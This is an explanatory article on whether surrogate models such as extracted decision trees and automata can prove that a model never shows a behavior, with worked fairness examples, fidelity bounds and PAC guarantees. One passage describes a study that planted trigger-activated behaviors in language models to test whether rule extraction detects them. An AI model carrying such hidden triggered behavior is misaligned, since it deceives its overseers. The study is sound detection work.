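# Can global explanations support claims that a model never exhibits a behavior?

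## What a claim of "never" asserts and what a global explanation is

A global explanation describes a whole machine-learning model in a form people can read, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a short formula. Engineers make one when the model, often a neural network or a collection of hundreds of decision trees, has too many parts for anyone to follow. A local explanation covers only a single decision. Because a global explanation is meant to cover everything the model does, people also use it to infer what the model does not do. If race appears nowhere in the rules, they conclude that the model never uses race. Whether that follows depends on what "never" covers and how closely the explanation matches the model.

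Lenders have a practical reason to care about claims of "never". Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits creditors from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", unless the law permits or requires it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since eliminated or narrowed three of the regulation's protections, and two nonprofit groups sued over this in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them. Whatever the courts decide, a lender under a prohibition of this kind has to show that it does not consider the prohibited characteristics, even for applications that nobody has filed yet.

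### Universal claims and their domains

A claim that a model never does something has the form

for all x in D, not B(x)

where x is an input, B(x) means that the model shows the behavior on x, and D is the domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers. One input in D on which the model shows the behavior is a counterexample and refutes the claim. Any number of harmless inputs, short of all of them, leaves it unproved. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, draw the matching line between two kinds of work on fairness. An audit searches for a witness, meaning an input or pair of inputs that violates the criterion. Verification proves that no witness exists within a specified domain. An audit that finds nothing has not become a verification.

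For example, an invented loan model takes each applicant's income, debt and job tenure, all sorted into bands from 0 to 9, and their group, A or B. That gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 possible inputs. The model approves applicants whose income is at least 5, except that it refuses everyone in group B with debt 9 and tenure 0.

The claim that this model never refuses an applicant with income of 5 or more is false over all 2,000 inputs, where it has five counterexamples, one for each income band from 5 to 9. The same claim is true over the 1,800 inputs with debt of 8 or less. A claim of "never" is therefore incomplete unless it states its domain D. Without that, two people can disagree about the claim and both be right, because each has a different D in mind.

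Three choices of domain are common: every possible input, a declared subset, and the inputs the model receives in use. Work on individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions, uses the first two. In *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), global individual fairness always covers the entire input space, while the local version often covers only regions around given inputs. The third choice is natural for a bank, which may care only about people resembling its customers. But nobody can list the inputs received in use in advance, and Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) point out in *Fairness Testing* that restricting inputs this way can mask discrimination that the software would show elsewhere. It can also make the software appear to discriminate when two characteristics are correlated in the chosen population.

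### Surrogates and fidelity

There is more than one kind of global explanation. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) applies the term global explainability to techniques that capture a model's behavior across the entire input space, and it includes methods that only rank inputs by importance. Other researchers define global explanations formally and compute them from the model itself. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) call a set of features a global sufficient reason if, for every input, fixing those features determines the output regardless of the other features' values. This kind of explanation covers all inputs by definition. In the loan model, the only global sufficient reason is the full set of four features, because each feature affects the output for at least one input.

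The kind that people most often read as a description of the whole model is the surrogate, a simpler model that someone fits to imitate the original's outputs. Vidal and Ferry write the general task as minimizing

L(g, h) + λR(g)

over a class of readable models g. Here h is the original, L measures how far g departs from it, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Fitting methods vary a good deal, but nearly all of them face this trade. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, add coverage, the region of inputs over which the surrogate is supposed to hold. Shrinking the region makes a simple and accurate surrogate easier to find, and makes it less useful to anyone with a question about the whole model.

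Fidelity is the usual measure of success. For a surrogate g, a model f and a distribution P over inputs,

fidelity = the probability that g(x) = f(x), when x comes from P.

Fidelity depends on the distribution of inputs as much as a universal claim depends on its domain. In a toy example, Poyiadzi and colleagues compared a decision tree of depth 5 with seven leaves to the original model on a grid of points spanning the range of the data, and the two agreed at 92% of the points. They used the grid for illustration and advise against it in general. Most evaluations use a finite sample of data. The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) also records variants of fidelity, such as computing it separately for each class when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

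A surrogate's fidelity is its agreement with the model, which is different from its accuracy, or agreement with the truth. In the experiments in *Faithful to What?* (2025), simple linear surrogates closely tracked a neural network's outputs but predicted worse than the network, and sometimes worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. That is a problem for someone who wants to use the surrogate for prediction, but not for a claim of "never", which concerns what the model does, whether or not its outputs are correct. Fidelity is therefore the right measure for such a claim, and the difficulty is how much fidelity the claim needs.

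### The inference from surrogate to model

The argument from a global explanation to a universal claim has three steps.

1. The surrogate lacks the behavior on every input in D.
2. The surrogate agrees with the model.
3. So the model lacks the behavior on every input in D.

Suppose that an analyst fits a surrogate to the loan model and obtains the short rule "approve when income is at least 5", which doesn't use group. The rule agrees with the model on 1,995 of the 2,000 inputs, a fidelity of 99.75 percent if every input counts equally. Fidelity is similarly high when measured separately for each outcome, since the rule matches all 995 of the model's approvals and 1,000 of its 1,005 refusals. The analyst concludes that group never affects the decision, which is wrong because switching the group from A to B changes the model's decision for five of the 1,000 combinations of income, debt and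 tenure.

Both premises are true as the analyst would report them, but the conclusion is false. It would follow if "agrees" meant that the surrogate and the model give the same output on every input in D, which is functional equivalence. Vidal and Ferry call explanations that meet this standard "faithful surrogates", and they observe that the most common surrogates are approximate and require agreement only on a finite set of instances. Fidelity of 99.75 percent allows five disagreements, and in the loan model all five occur where the model exhibits the behavior in question. This is unsurprising, because a penalty on complexity pushes the fitting procedure to drop exceptions that cover few inputs. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists this among the trade-offs of global surrogates, which can smooth away distinct regimes in the model they approximate.

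The behavior must also be defined in terms of outputs, because agreement between outputs lets us transfer only claims about outputs from the explanation to the model. Two programs can return identical answers on every input even if one of them looks up the applicant's group, stores it and then ignores it. Functional equivalence is therefore enough to determine whether B(x) holds if B(x) means "the decision depends on group", but not if it means "the program computes the applicant's group somewhere inside".

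### Attribute invariance

The loan claim concerns a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that a decision is not supposed to depend on. Write an input as (x, a), where a is the protected attribute and x is everything else. The model has attribute invariance if

f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for all x and for all values a and a′.

For software in general, Galhotra and colleagues define a program as causally fair with respect to a characteristic if, for all inputs, changing that characteristic does not change the output. They also score a program by the fraction of inputs for which some change to the characteristic changes the output. The loan model scores 10 in 2,000, since each of the five pairs contributes both of its members. The universal claim holds only if the score is exactly zero. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien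 (2025) are equally strict and count a whole decision process as biased if even one individual's outcome would change with the protected feature. Determining whether such an individual exists can take a great deal of computation for a large model.

A counterexample to invariance is a pair of inputs. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) stress in *Fairness Invariants* that no single input can violate the property, because a violation is a difference between two decisions. For example, the refusal of a group B applicant with income 7, debt 9 and tenure 0 is part of a violation only if the same application with group A gets a different decision. D therefore has to specify which pairs count.

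That choice can change whether a model passes. Suppose that nobody in group A ever has debt 9 and tenure 0, and compare the loan model with a second model that refuses everyone with those values, whatever their group. The two models give the same decision to every applicant who can exist, but over the full grid the original violates invariance in five pairs and the second in none. Sonna and Grastien prove more generally that whenever the known facts about real people let another feature stand in for the protected one, one can construct two decision processes that agree on all real people, although only one is biased by the pairwise definition. Limiting D to pairs in which both people could exist does not fix the definition, because the original model would then pass while still refusing applicants with debt 9 and tenure 0 by a rule that names their group.

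### Proxy use and unequal outcomes

Many lending models never receive the protected attribute. According to the FDIC, a US bank regulator, Regulation B generally bars creditors from requesting information about the prohibited characteristics, with exceptions such as monitoring compliance. A model that does not take the attribute as an input trivially satisfies attribute invariance, since there is nothing to vary. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) makes the same point about tests for explicit use of an attribute, which require the attribute to be an input to the model.

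Such a model may still rely on a proxy, an input that correlates with the protected attribute and can carry its influence. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes several relationships that people conflate when they talk about proxies. Capacity is how accurately a feature can recreate the protected attribute. Zip code, for example, has capacity for race where neighborhoods are segregated. Proxy use is causal, meaning that the feature's value helps produce the model's output. A model can ignore a feature that has capacity. Tschantz also notes that few researchers favor blindness, the policy of simply leaving out the protected attribute, because a learning algorithm can effectively rebuild it from the remaining features.

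Sonna and Grastien illustrate this with the German Credit Dataset, a collection of loan records that includes no single women borrowing to buy a car. They describe a man, Yahya, whom the model classifies as a good risk. The explanation he receives lists his age, savings, loan duration, purpose of credit and marital status. It doesn't mention gender, yet it can apply only to men.

Whether a test detects such effects depends on how one builds the pair. Akash and colleagues examine a small hiring program whose decision function reads only college rank and years of experience. In the applicant population, ethnicity affects college rank. Changing ethnicity alone cannot alter the decision, so the program passes the test of attribute invariance. When they also adjusted college rank to match the changed ethnicity, 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants received a different decision. A report that "changing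 ethnicity never changes the outcome" would be true of the decision function alone but false of the whole process, in which ethnicity affects college rank.

Outcome disparity is a different matter again. It is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive a given decision, and it compares totals where invariance compares individuals. Galhotra and colleagues describe a lender that gives loans to a random 30 percent of one group and to the 30 percent of another group with the most savings. The shares are equal and the treatment plainly is not. Variants of the loan model separate the two properties in the same way, if every combination of income, debt and tenure counts once for each group:

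| Rule, added to "approve when income is at least 5" | Pairs in which group changes the decision | Approvals in group A, of 1,000 | Approvals in group B, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: refuse B at debt 9, tenure 0 | 5 | 500 | 495 |
| Mirrored exceptions: also refuse A at debt 9, tenure 1 | 10 | 495 | 495 |
| Exception for everyone: refuse A and B at debt 9, tenure 0 | 0 | 495 | 495 |
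| Surrogate: no exception | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The mirrored exceptions double the number of violations but remove the disparity. Real applicants are not spread evenly over the grid, so a disparity can also occur without any violations. If 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B have an income of at least 5, the surrogate's rule approves the two groups at those rates, even though it gives both applicants in every pair the same decision.

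In US law, a disparate impact claim alleges that a neutral practice falls harder on one group. Proof of invariance would not answer such a claim. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing these claims in 2026, in line with other federal agencies.

### When the attribute has no column

In a table, a tester can switch a person's group by editing one cell, although changing the sex may also require changing "husband" to "wife", as Akash and colleagues note. A résumé or letter has no cell for race, so whoever makes the claim has to construct pairs of texts, and the claim covers only the changes made between the texts in each pair.

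Tests for racial bias usually vary names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles across 6,006 job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. This controls the comparison well, but a name only suggests a person's race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), which draws on a pool of 320 first names for eight combinations of race and gender, treats its group labels as shorthand for what the names suggest. A model whose decision never changed across all of these names could still respond to other signals of race, such as a club membership or a place of birth.

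Swapping identity words inside running text causes other problems. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) studies classifiers that flag toxic comments, and finds that some substitutions make no sense because the word has several meanings, while others change what the text says. Replacing "black" with "white" in "black power" produces a slogan with a different history, and a classifier may be right to score the two differently. It would be wrong to demand invariance over every mechanical swap in such text. Somebody has to decide which pairs should match, and that decision is part of D.

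Deleting the obvious markers does not settle the question either. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, built 620 résumés that differed only in a section on activities, interests and community involvement, with the declared language held constant. Nine open language models recovered the intended ethnic background at an average rate of 0.757. The same résumés had no detectable effect on screening, and the researchers put any common difference in suitability scores between minority and Anglo candidates below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. These results show that the models can infer ethnic background, but they don't establish whether the models use it in screening. Chen and Xiao say that their screening measures lack the resolution to separate faint signals from noise. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models set in Singapore, markers that survived anonymization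 did lead to measurable differences in hiring outcomes.

A last difficulty is that, for a language model, f(x, a) may not be a single value. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times each. The verdict, "fit" or "not fit", differed from the model's most frequent verdict on the same CV in 5.6 percent of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 1.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding a name or a stated demographic attribute removed between 24.5 and 50 percent of GPT-6 Luna's top-five candidates from the shortlist, but simply rerunning the model removed 29.6 percent. Read literally, the equation f(x, a) = f(x, a′) fails for such a model even when a and a′ are the same. To claim invariance, one then has to compare the probabilities of each output or fix the source of randomness so that every input has one answer.

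## How a surrogate model is extracted

Extraction methods differ in the access they need. In most, the analyst treats the original model as a black box, submitting inputs, called queries, and recording the outputs. Others use the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, or its internal activity. A query-only method works on any kind of model, but its evidence comes only from the inputs that somebody chose to run. A claim that the model never exhibits a behavior also covers the inputs nobody ran, so how the queries are chosen matters a great deal.

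### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a procedure that later methods still borrow from. TREPAN takes a trained neural network and its training data and produces a decision tree, which puts each input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf with a class label.

1. Run the network on every training example and replace the true label with the network's output. The tree will imitate the network, mistakes included.
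2. Start with a single leaf. From then on, always expand the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs.
3. Count the training examples at that leaf. If there are fewer than a set minimum (1,000 in the experiments), generate more inputs that would arrive there and label them with the network.
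4. Choose the test that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by adding conditions. The result can be an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes by meeting at least m of n listed conditions.
5. Use further queries to check each new branch. If nearly all of its inputs get the same output, close it as a leaf. Otherwise, put it in line for expansion.
6. Stop when no branch is waiting or when the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

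Step 3 addresses a weakness of ordinary tree learning. Each test divides the data, so a branch far down the tree may hold too few examples to choose the next test reliably. TREPAN adds artificial inputs to such a branch. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data and allows only values that satisfy the tests leading to that branch.

Drawing each feature separately ignores the correlations between features, so a query can describe a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. This is an advantage for a claim about every possible input, because the network gets tested on combinations that the data lack. But TREPAN models a categorical feature by counting how often each value occurs in the training data, so its queries never include a value that is missing from that data.

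The check in step 5 allows some exceptions. With the published settings, TREPAN closes a branch once it can be established with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the inputs there share one output. Suppose TREPAN runs on the loan model from the previous section, with training data spread evenly over the 2,000 possible inputs. The best first test is whether income is at least 5. Below 5, the model refuses everyone, so the branch closes. At 5 or above, the model approves 995 of 1,000 inputs, or 99.5 percent, so that branch closes too. The extracted rule is "approve when income is at least 5", which does not mention group.

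The surrogate omits the exception because of the tolerance, not because of the size limit or a lack of queries. Four ordinary tests, one each on income, debt, tenure and group, would reproduce the loan model exactly, and further queries would only strengthen TREPAN's evidence that the branch is above 95 percent.

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four datasets, using networks with at most 40 hidden units. The trees had between 9 and 12 tests on average. Their fidelity, the share of held-out examples on which a tree agreed with its network, ranged from 85.7 percent for a DNA task to 95.9 percent for congressional voting records.

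### Sampling from a fitted distribution

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also make fresh queries at every leaf, but they draw them from a different distribution than TREPAN does. Their algorithm first fits a distribution P to the training data. P is a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clusters that each have their own center and spread. Features vary independently within a cluster, but because the centers differ, the mixture retains some of the correlations between features that TREPAN's sampling leaves out.

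To examine a leaf, the algorithm draws n new points directly from the part of P that satisfies the leaf's tests. An older method, "born-again" trees, sampled from the whole distribution and discarded the points that missed the leaf, which left very few points deep in the tree. The algorithm then looks for the split that most reduces

H(f, C) = (1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) · Pr[C]

where f is the original model, C is the set of tests leading to a branch, and the sum runs over the possible outputs y. The first factor is zero when every input in the branch gets the same output. The second is the probability that an input reaches the branch at all. With two possible outputs the first factor is at most 0.5, so fixing a branch that one input in 200 reaches can improve the score by at most 0.0025. The algorithm will expand almost anything else first.

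Bastani and colleagues prove that, as n grows, their tree converges to the one the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples. This guarantee concerns sampling error, not whether the tree converges to the model. Even with unlimited samples, the greedy tree for the loan model would still be the rule on income if it were limited to one split. Vidal and Ferry call greedy tree induction a machine learning heuristic because it picks the best next split without considering the whole tree.

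The method had higher fidelity than CART, a standard tree learner, on every problem in the comparison. Its trees were also more stable than born-again trees, but they still varied between extractions. When the researchers used 20,000 samples per estimate to extract ten trees from a model of diabetes risk, pairs of trees had the same test at an average of 67 percent of corresponding positions.

One of their examples, which resembles the question about group, is a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. In theory, it should act the same way wherever the cart is. The extracted tree depended on the cart's position, and the researchers confirmed that the controller did too. Two runs of the original controller that differ only in position are enough to confirm such a dependence. But if the tree had contained no test on position, no pair of runs could have confirmed that the controller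 ignores it.

### Distillation from existing records

Auditors often can't run queries at all, because the company that owns the model won't let them. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, worked only with records that a model had already scored. They used distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another. Their student is additive:

score = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

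Each hᵢ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the score, and each hᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Fitting minimizes the average squared difference between the student's scores and the original model's. The researchers then fitted a second model of the same form to actual outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaulted, and compared the two models' curves.

One test of the method bears directly on negative claims. The Chicago Police Department had released data behind a score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data contained 16 features, but the department said that its model used only eight of them and did not use race or sex. The student received all 16 and, consistent with the department's account, gave weight to those eight and essentially none to the others, even though the model fitted to outcomes found a signal in the others.

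However, a flat curve is an average, so it can hide effects that cancel out. In the variant of the loan model with mirrored exceptions, each group has its own exception at a different tenure. If all inputs count equally, the best additive student has an exactly flat curve for group, even though group changes some decisions. Only a term that combines group with another feature, such as tenure, would show this effect.

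The student also has to fit the original model well. For COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts reoffending, none of the students had a typical error below about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Tan and colleagues found evidence that the public records lacked features that COMPAS uses. With so poor a fit, a flat curve for a feature would be weak evidence that COMPAS ignores it.

*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses another method to build a global explanation from a fixed dataset. It starts with many simple models, each fitted to the original model's behavior around one record, and keeps a few that together come within a set error on as many records as possible. Five were often enough. The selection is greedy, adding whichever model covers the most remaining records, and it achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage. A local model that fits only a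 few unusual records would therefore be among the last chosen.

### Automata learned by queries

For models that read sequences, the surrogate can be a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads each symbol and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. The standard procedure is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) sets it out as a loop:

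1. Build a candidate automaton from membership queries, each of which finds out whether the original accepts one particular sequence.
2. Make an equivalence query, which finds out whether the candidate and the original agree on every sequence. If they do, stop.
3. If they don't, the query returns a counterexample. Use it to improve the candidate, and repeat.

TREPAN can make only membership queries. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that a finite number of these is generally not enough to identify the target. An equivalence query covers every sequence at once, so a positive answer would establish that the surrogate is functionally equivalent to the target.

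Answering equivalence queries is generally intractable for neural networks, however, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) points out. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) therefore approximates the answers. A recurrent network updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol. The method divides the space of hidden states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second automaton, which it compares with the L\* candidate. If the two disagree about a sequence, the method checks the network's output for it. If the candidate is wrong, the sequence is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them.

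The loop ends when the two automata agree or when it hits a limit on time or size, which the researchers added because some networks led to automata with more than 30,000 states. They state that agreement does not guarantee that the extracted automaton is equivalent to the network. They can show that every state in the extracted automaton traces back to a concrete input, so its complexity comes from the network and not from the method. The procedure also found errors in networks with perfect test scores. However, it does not guarantee that the automaton includes everything the network does.

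### Programs read from the weights

Weiss and colleagues look at a network's hidden states, while other methods translate its weights. Early versions broke small networks down into rules. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their transformers are small, and each learned a single task, such as sorting a list or copying a string.

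Their method first rewrites the weights as a program. This translation is exact when one kind of layer behaves linearly. The program can be unreadable. For one transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, it ran to 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes every part it can without changing the output much, which left three lines in this example. The researchers call an extraction successful if the short program gives the same answer as the transformer on at least 90 percent of randomly drawn inputs.

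By that standard, Huang and colleagues succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages where a transformer could handle longer inputs than it was trained on. They failed on the six tasks and languages where it could not. Access to the weights provides a complete starting point, but people read the pruned program, and a 90 percent threshold leaves the same kind of gap as a sampled tree. Huang and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

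### A decision tree for one slice of BERT

Researchers who extract rules from a language model usually pick a narrow piece of its behavior. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) studied occupational gender bias in the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, four models from the late 2010s that fill in blanks in text. Every query followed the template "[blank] was born [when] [where] and is a [occupation]." Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations gave 360 possible sentences. The output was the pronoun, "she" or "he", that the model preferred for the blank.

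Their procedure, TREPAC, is similar to TREPAN but draws all its sentences at the start and doesn't add more for branches that few sentences reach. It then splits on the feature that best separates "she" from "he" and stops when no branch needs expanding, the tree reaches its size limit, or the number of mismatches in the sample is low enough. The researchers set size limits of 3, 6, 10 and 18 tests and allowed between 0 and 15 mismatches. They derived the sample sizes, 124 to 546 sentences, from a statistical guarantee. They ran each of the resulting 16 settings ten times for each language model.

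Occupation mattered most to the choice of pronoun, ahead of birth period and location. Among the listed rules, the most common was that a nurse is female, with a frequency of 0.50, followed by rules that an industrialist, a footballer and a boxer are male. These results agree with an earlier study that used a different algorithm to extract rules from the same models.

Because there are only 360 sentences, the researchers could also count every disagreement. With 10 tests and 409 draws, the trees differed from RoBERTa-base on an average of 20.2 sentences and from BERT-large on 3.2. Running each sentence once would have taken fewer queries than the 409 draws and left no disagreements to estimate. If each draw was equally likely to be any sentence, 409 draws would miss about 115 of the 360.

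The list of common rules has none for singers or violinists, but these occupations may still affect the pronoun. A tree with three tests can use at most three of the 22 features. All sentences that fail those tests end up in the same leaf and get the same label, even if the model's outputs for them differ.

The slice also leaves out most of what the models do, because the trees cover only one English sentence pattern and eight occupations. They record which pronoun a model preferred but not by how much, so a model that slightly prefers "he" looks the same as one that is nearly certain. Even a tree with no test on occupation would not have shown that the model is free of occupational bias in longer texts, other languages, or tasks other than choosing a pronoun.

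### Rules from newer language models

More recent work applies rule extraction to models that generate text. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) planted behaviors with known triggers in language models and tested whether extraction would recover them, a check that most extraction studies lack. It converted topics and the models' answers into numerical scores and searched for rules connecting the two. Its method, RuleSHAP, recovered the exact planted rule more often than older rule extractors did, and with fewer rules. Planting behaviors makes it possible to measure how often a method misses one, which is the error that matters for a claim of absence. The measurement applies only to triggers like the planted ones.

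Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, use RuleSHAP as one step in a method that also examines the model's internals. For arithmetic problems, a language model first generates conditions such as "first operand divisible by 3", and RuleSHAP combines the useful ones into rules that predict when the studied model succeeds. The method then switches off individual neurons and learns rules that predict when this changes the result. In six pairings of models and tasks, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, it found 1,749 influential neurons. For 399 of them, the rule's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual effect on held-out cases, while no extracted rule described the effects of the other three quarters that well. Sovrano and colleagues note that surrogates of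 highly complex models tend to lose faithfulness unless they become complex themselves or cover only a small region.

In *RuleChef* (2026), a language model writes the rules, which run as ordinary code. It can work from labeled examples, corrections or the observed behavior of another model. The system tests the rules on held-out data, groups the failures and prompts the language model to fix them. This loop resembles L\*, with the held-out data in place of the equivalence query. A behavior absent from that data produces no failure, so the loop doesn't prompt the language model to add a rule for it.

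### Choices that decide what a surrogate can miss

The query distribution limits what any of these procedures can find. If no applicant in the loan model's training data had debt 9, TREPAN would never generate one, and it would return the same tree even if the model refused everyone in group B at that level of debt. Rare values cause a milder version of the problem. In the diabetes study, 10 percent of patients at one healthcare provider had a diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, compared with 1 percent at another, and the diagnosis never appeared in trees extracted from models trained on the second provider's patients. We can't tell from the trees alone whether those models ignored the diagnosis or the trees left it out because so few inputs had it.

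A size limit keeps the surrogate readable but forces it to omit something. All four features affect the loan model's decisions, so no tree with three single-feature tests can match it exactly. A greedy tree would use its three tests on income, debt and tenure, leaving group untested, and would match the model no better than the rule on income alone. Craven and Shavlik acknowledge that in some domains only a very large tree would describe a network with high fidelity.

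A surrogate can use only the features it is given, however large it grows. If an analyst leaves out the group column, the surrogate can still reach high fidelity, but group can't appear in it. For this reason, Tan and colleagues deliberately give the surrogate race and gender, even when the original model is not supposed to use them. For text, someone has to define the features first. The BERT trees could contain only the 22 features in the template, and the arithmetic rules could contain only conditions that a person or a language model had proposed.

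The stopping rule can hide even a large effect. Suppose that a model approves homeowners in group A and renters in group B and refuses everyone else, and that the four combinations are equally common. Changing an applicant's group would then always change the decision. But splitting on either group or home ownership alone leaves half of each branch approved, so neither split improves the score. The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues stops when no split improves the score, so with perfect estimates it would return a single leaf with no tests. A fidelity of 50 percent would reveal the problem. But if the same pattern occurred only within a branch that receives 1 percent of inputs, it would lower fidelity by only half a percentage point.

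## What a fidelity score proves about rare behavior

A fidelity score does support a conclusion about the original model, but the conclusion concerns how often a behavior occurs. Let f be the model and g the surrogate, and let B be a behavior that shows in a single input and its output, such as refusing an applicant with income of 5 or more. Wherever f and g give the same output, either both show B or neither does. So if f shows B on some input, then either g shows it there too or the two disagree. For inputs drawn from a distribution P,

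Pr[f shows B] ≤ Pr[g shows B] + Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)].

The last term is 1 − fidelity. If the surrogate never shows B, the first term on the right is zero, so the model shows B on at most a fraction 1 − fidelity of inputs.

This bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the disagreements, because every one of them might be an instance of B, as in the loan model. If all 2,000 inputs are equally likely, the rule "approve when income is at least 5" has a fidelity of 99.75 percent and never refuses anyone with such an income, but the model refuses such applicants on the other 0.25 percent of inputs.

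Reported fidelities for extracted trees are often low enough for the trees to miss fairly common behaviors. The best average in Craven and Shavlik's experiments was 95.9 percent, so a behavior absent from those trees could still occur on about 4 inputs in 100. If a model does something once in 10,000 inputs, a surrogate that omits it loses only 0.01 percentage points of fidelity, and a test set of 1,000 random inputs has a 90 percent chance of containing no example of it.

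### Attribute invariance needs a second disagreement term

A violation of attribute invariance involves two inputs, so one fidelity score is not enough. Take an applicant (x, a) from P and write a′ for the other group. Suppose that the surrogate gives (x, a) and (x, a′) the same decision but the model does not. The surrogate must then be wrong about at least one of the two. Therefore

Pr[f(x, a) ≠ f(x, a′)] ≤ Pr[g(x, a) ≠ g(x, a′)] + Pr[f(x, a) ≠ g(x, a)] + Pr[f(x, a′) ≠ g(x, a′)].

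The first term on the right is zero for a surrogate that doesn't use group. The second is the usual 1 − fidelity. The third is how often the surrogate and the model disagree after every applicant's group is switched, which an ordinary fidelity test does not measure.

In the loan model, switching group changes the decision for five combinations of income, debt and tenure. Suppose that applicants with these combinations make up 0.01 percent of a lender's applicants, half from each group. The rule on income is wrong about those in group B, who are 0.005 percent of all applicants, so its fidelity is 99.995 percent. After the switch, it is wrong about those who were originally in group A, another 0.005 percent. The two terms add up to 0.01 percent, which is also the true share of applicants whose decision depends on group, so the model meets the bound exactly.

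Now suppose that all the applicants with these combinations belong to group A. The rule then matches the model on every real applicant, so its fidelity is 100 percent. Switching group would still change the decision for 1 applicant in 10,000, and all of that 0.01 percent comes from the third term. Perfect fidelity on the data therefore doesn't limit how often the model can violate invariance.

An auditor with query access can easily measure the third term by editing the group in each test record, running both models again and counting the disagreements. An auditor who has only records that the model has already scored, as Tan and colleagues did, can't do this. The work also grows with the number of groups, because the bound needs a separate term for each value of the attribute, measured with that value assigned to every applicant. An attribute with five values needs five terms.

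### PAC guarantees for extracted trees

Both bounds use the true rate of disagreement, but an analyst sees only a sample. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee accounts for this with two numbers, ε and δ. "Approximately" means that the surrogate and the model disagree on at most a share ε of inputs from P. "Probably" means that the chance of drawing a sample for which this limit fails is at most δ.

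Suppose the analyst draws m inputs from P, runs the model on them, and picks, from a finite set H of candidate trees, one that matches the model on all m inputs.

1. Call a tree bad if its true rate of disagreement is above ε. A bad tree matches the model on one random input with probability below 1 − ε.
2. It matches on all m inputs with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad trees, so the probability that any of them matches the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm).
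4. Keeping this at or below δ requires

m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

This standard result appears as a theorem in university lecture notes such as *Lecture-06*. With a million candidate trees and δ = 5 percent, guaranteeing ε = 1 percent takes about 1,700 queries. Guaranteeing ε = 0.01 percent takes about 168,000, and no finite number of queries guarantees ε = 0.

The one exception is that if the domain is finite and every input has at least some known, nonzero probability, a small enough ε rules out even a single disagreement. If the 2,000 loan inputs are equally likely, this takes about 33,600 random queries, while running every input once takes only 2,000.

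A fidelity guarantee can be correct even when the explanation omits the behavior in question. In the earlier lender example, the exception covers 0.005 percent of applicants, so a sample of 1,700 has a 92 percent chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the income rule matches the model on the whole sample, and the analyst can correctly certify that the two agree for at least 99 percent of applicants. In a sample of 168,000, about eight applicants would contradict the rule, and the analyst would have to find a tree that includes the exception.

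Real extracted trees rarely match their whole sample. Ozaki and colleagues, whose trees for BERT the previous section described, therefore extend the guarantee to trees that make up to k errors on it. Their theorem requires

m ≥ (1/ε)[ln(|H|(k + 1)ε^(1−k)/δ) + k] + k.

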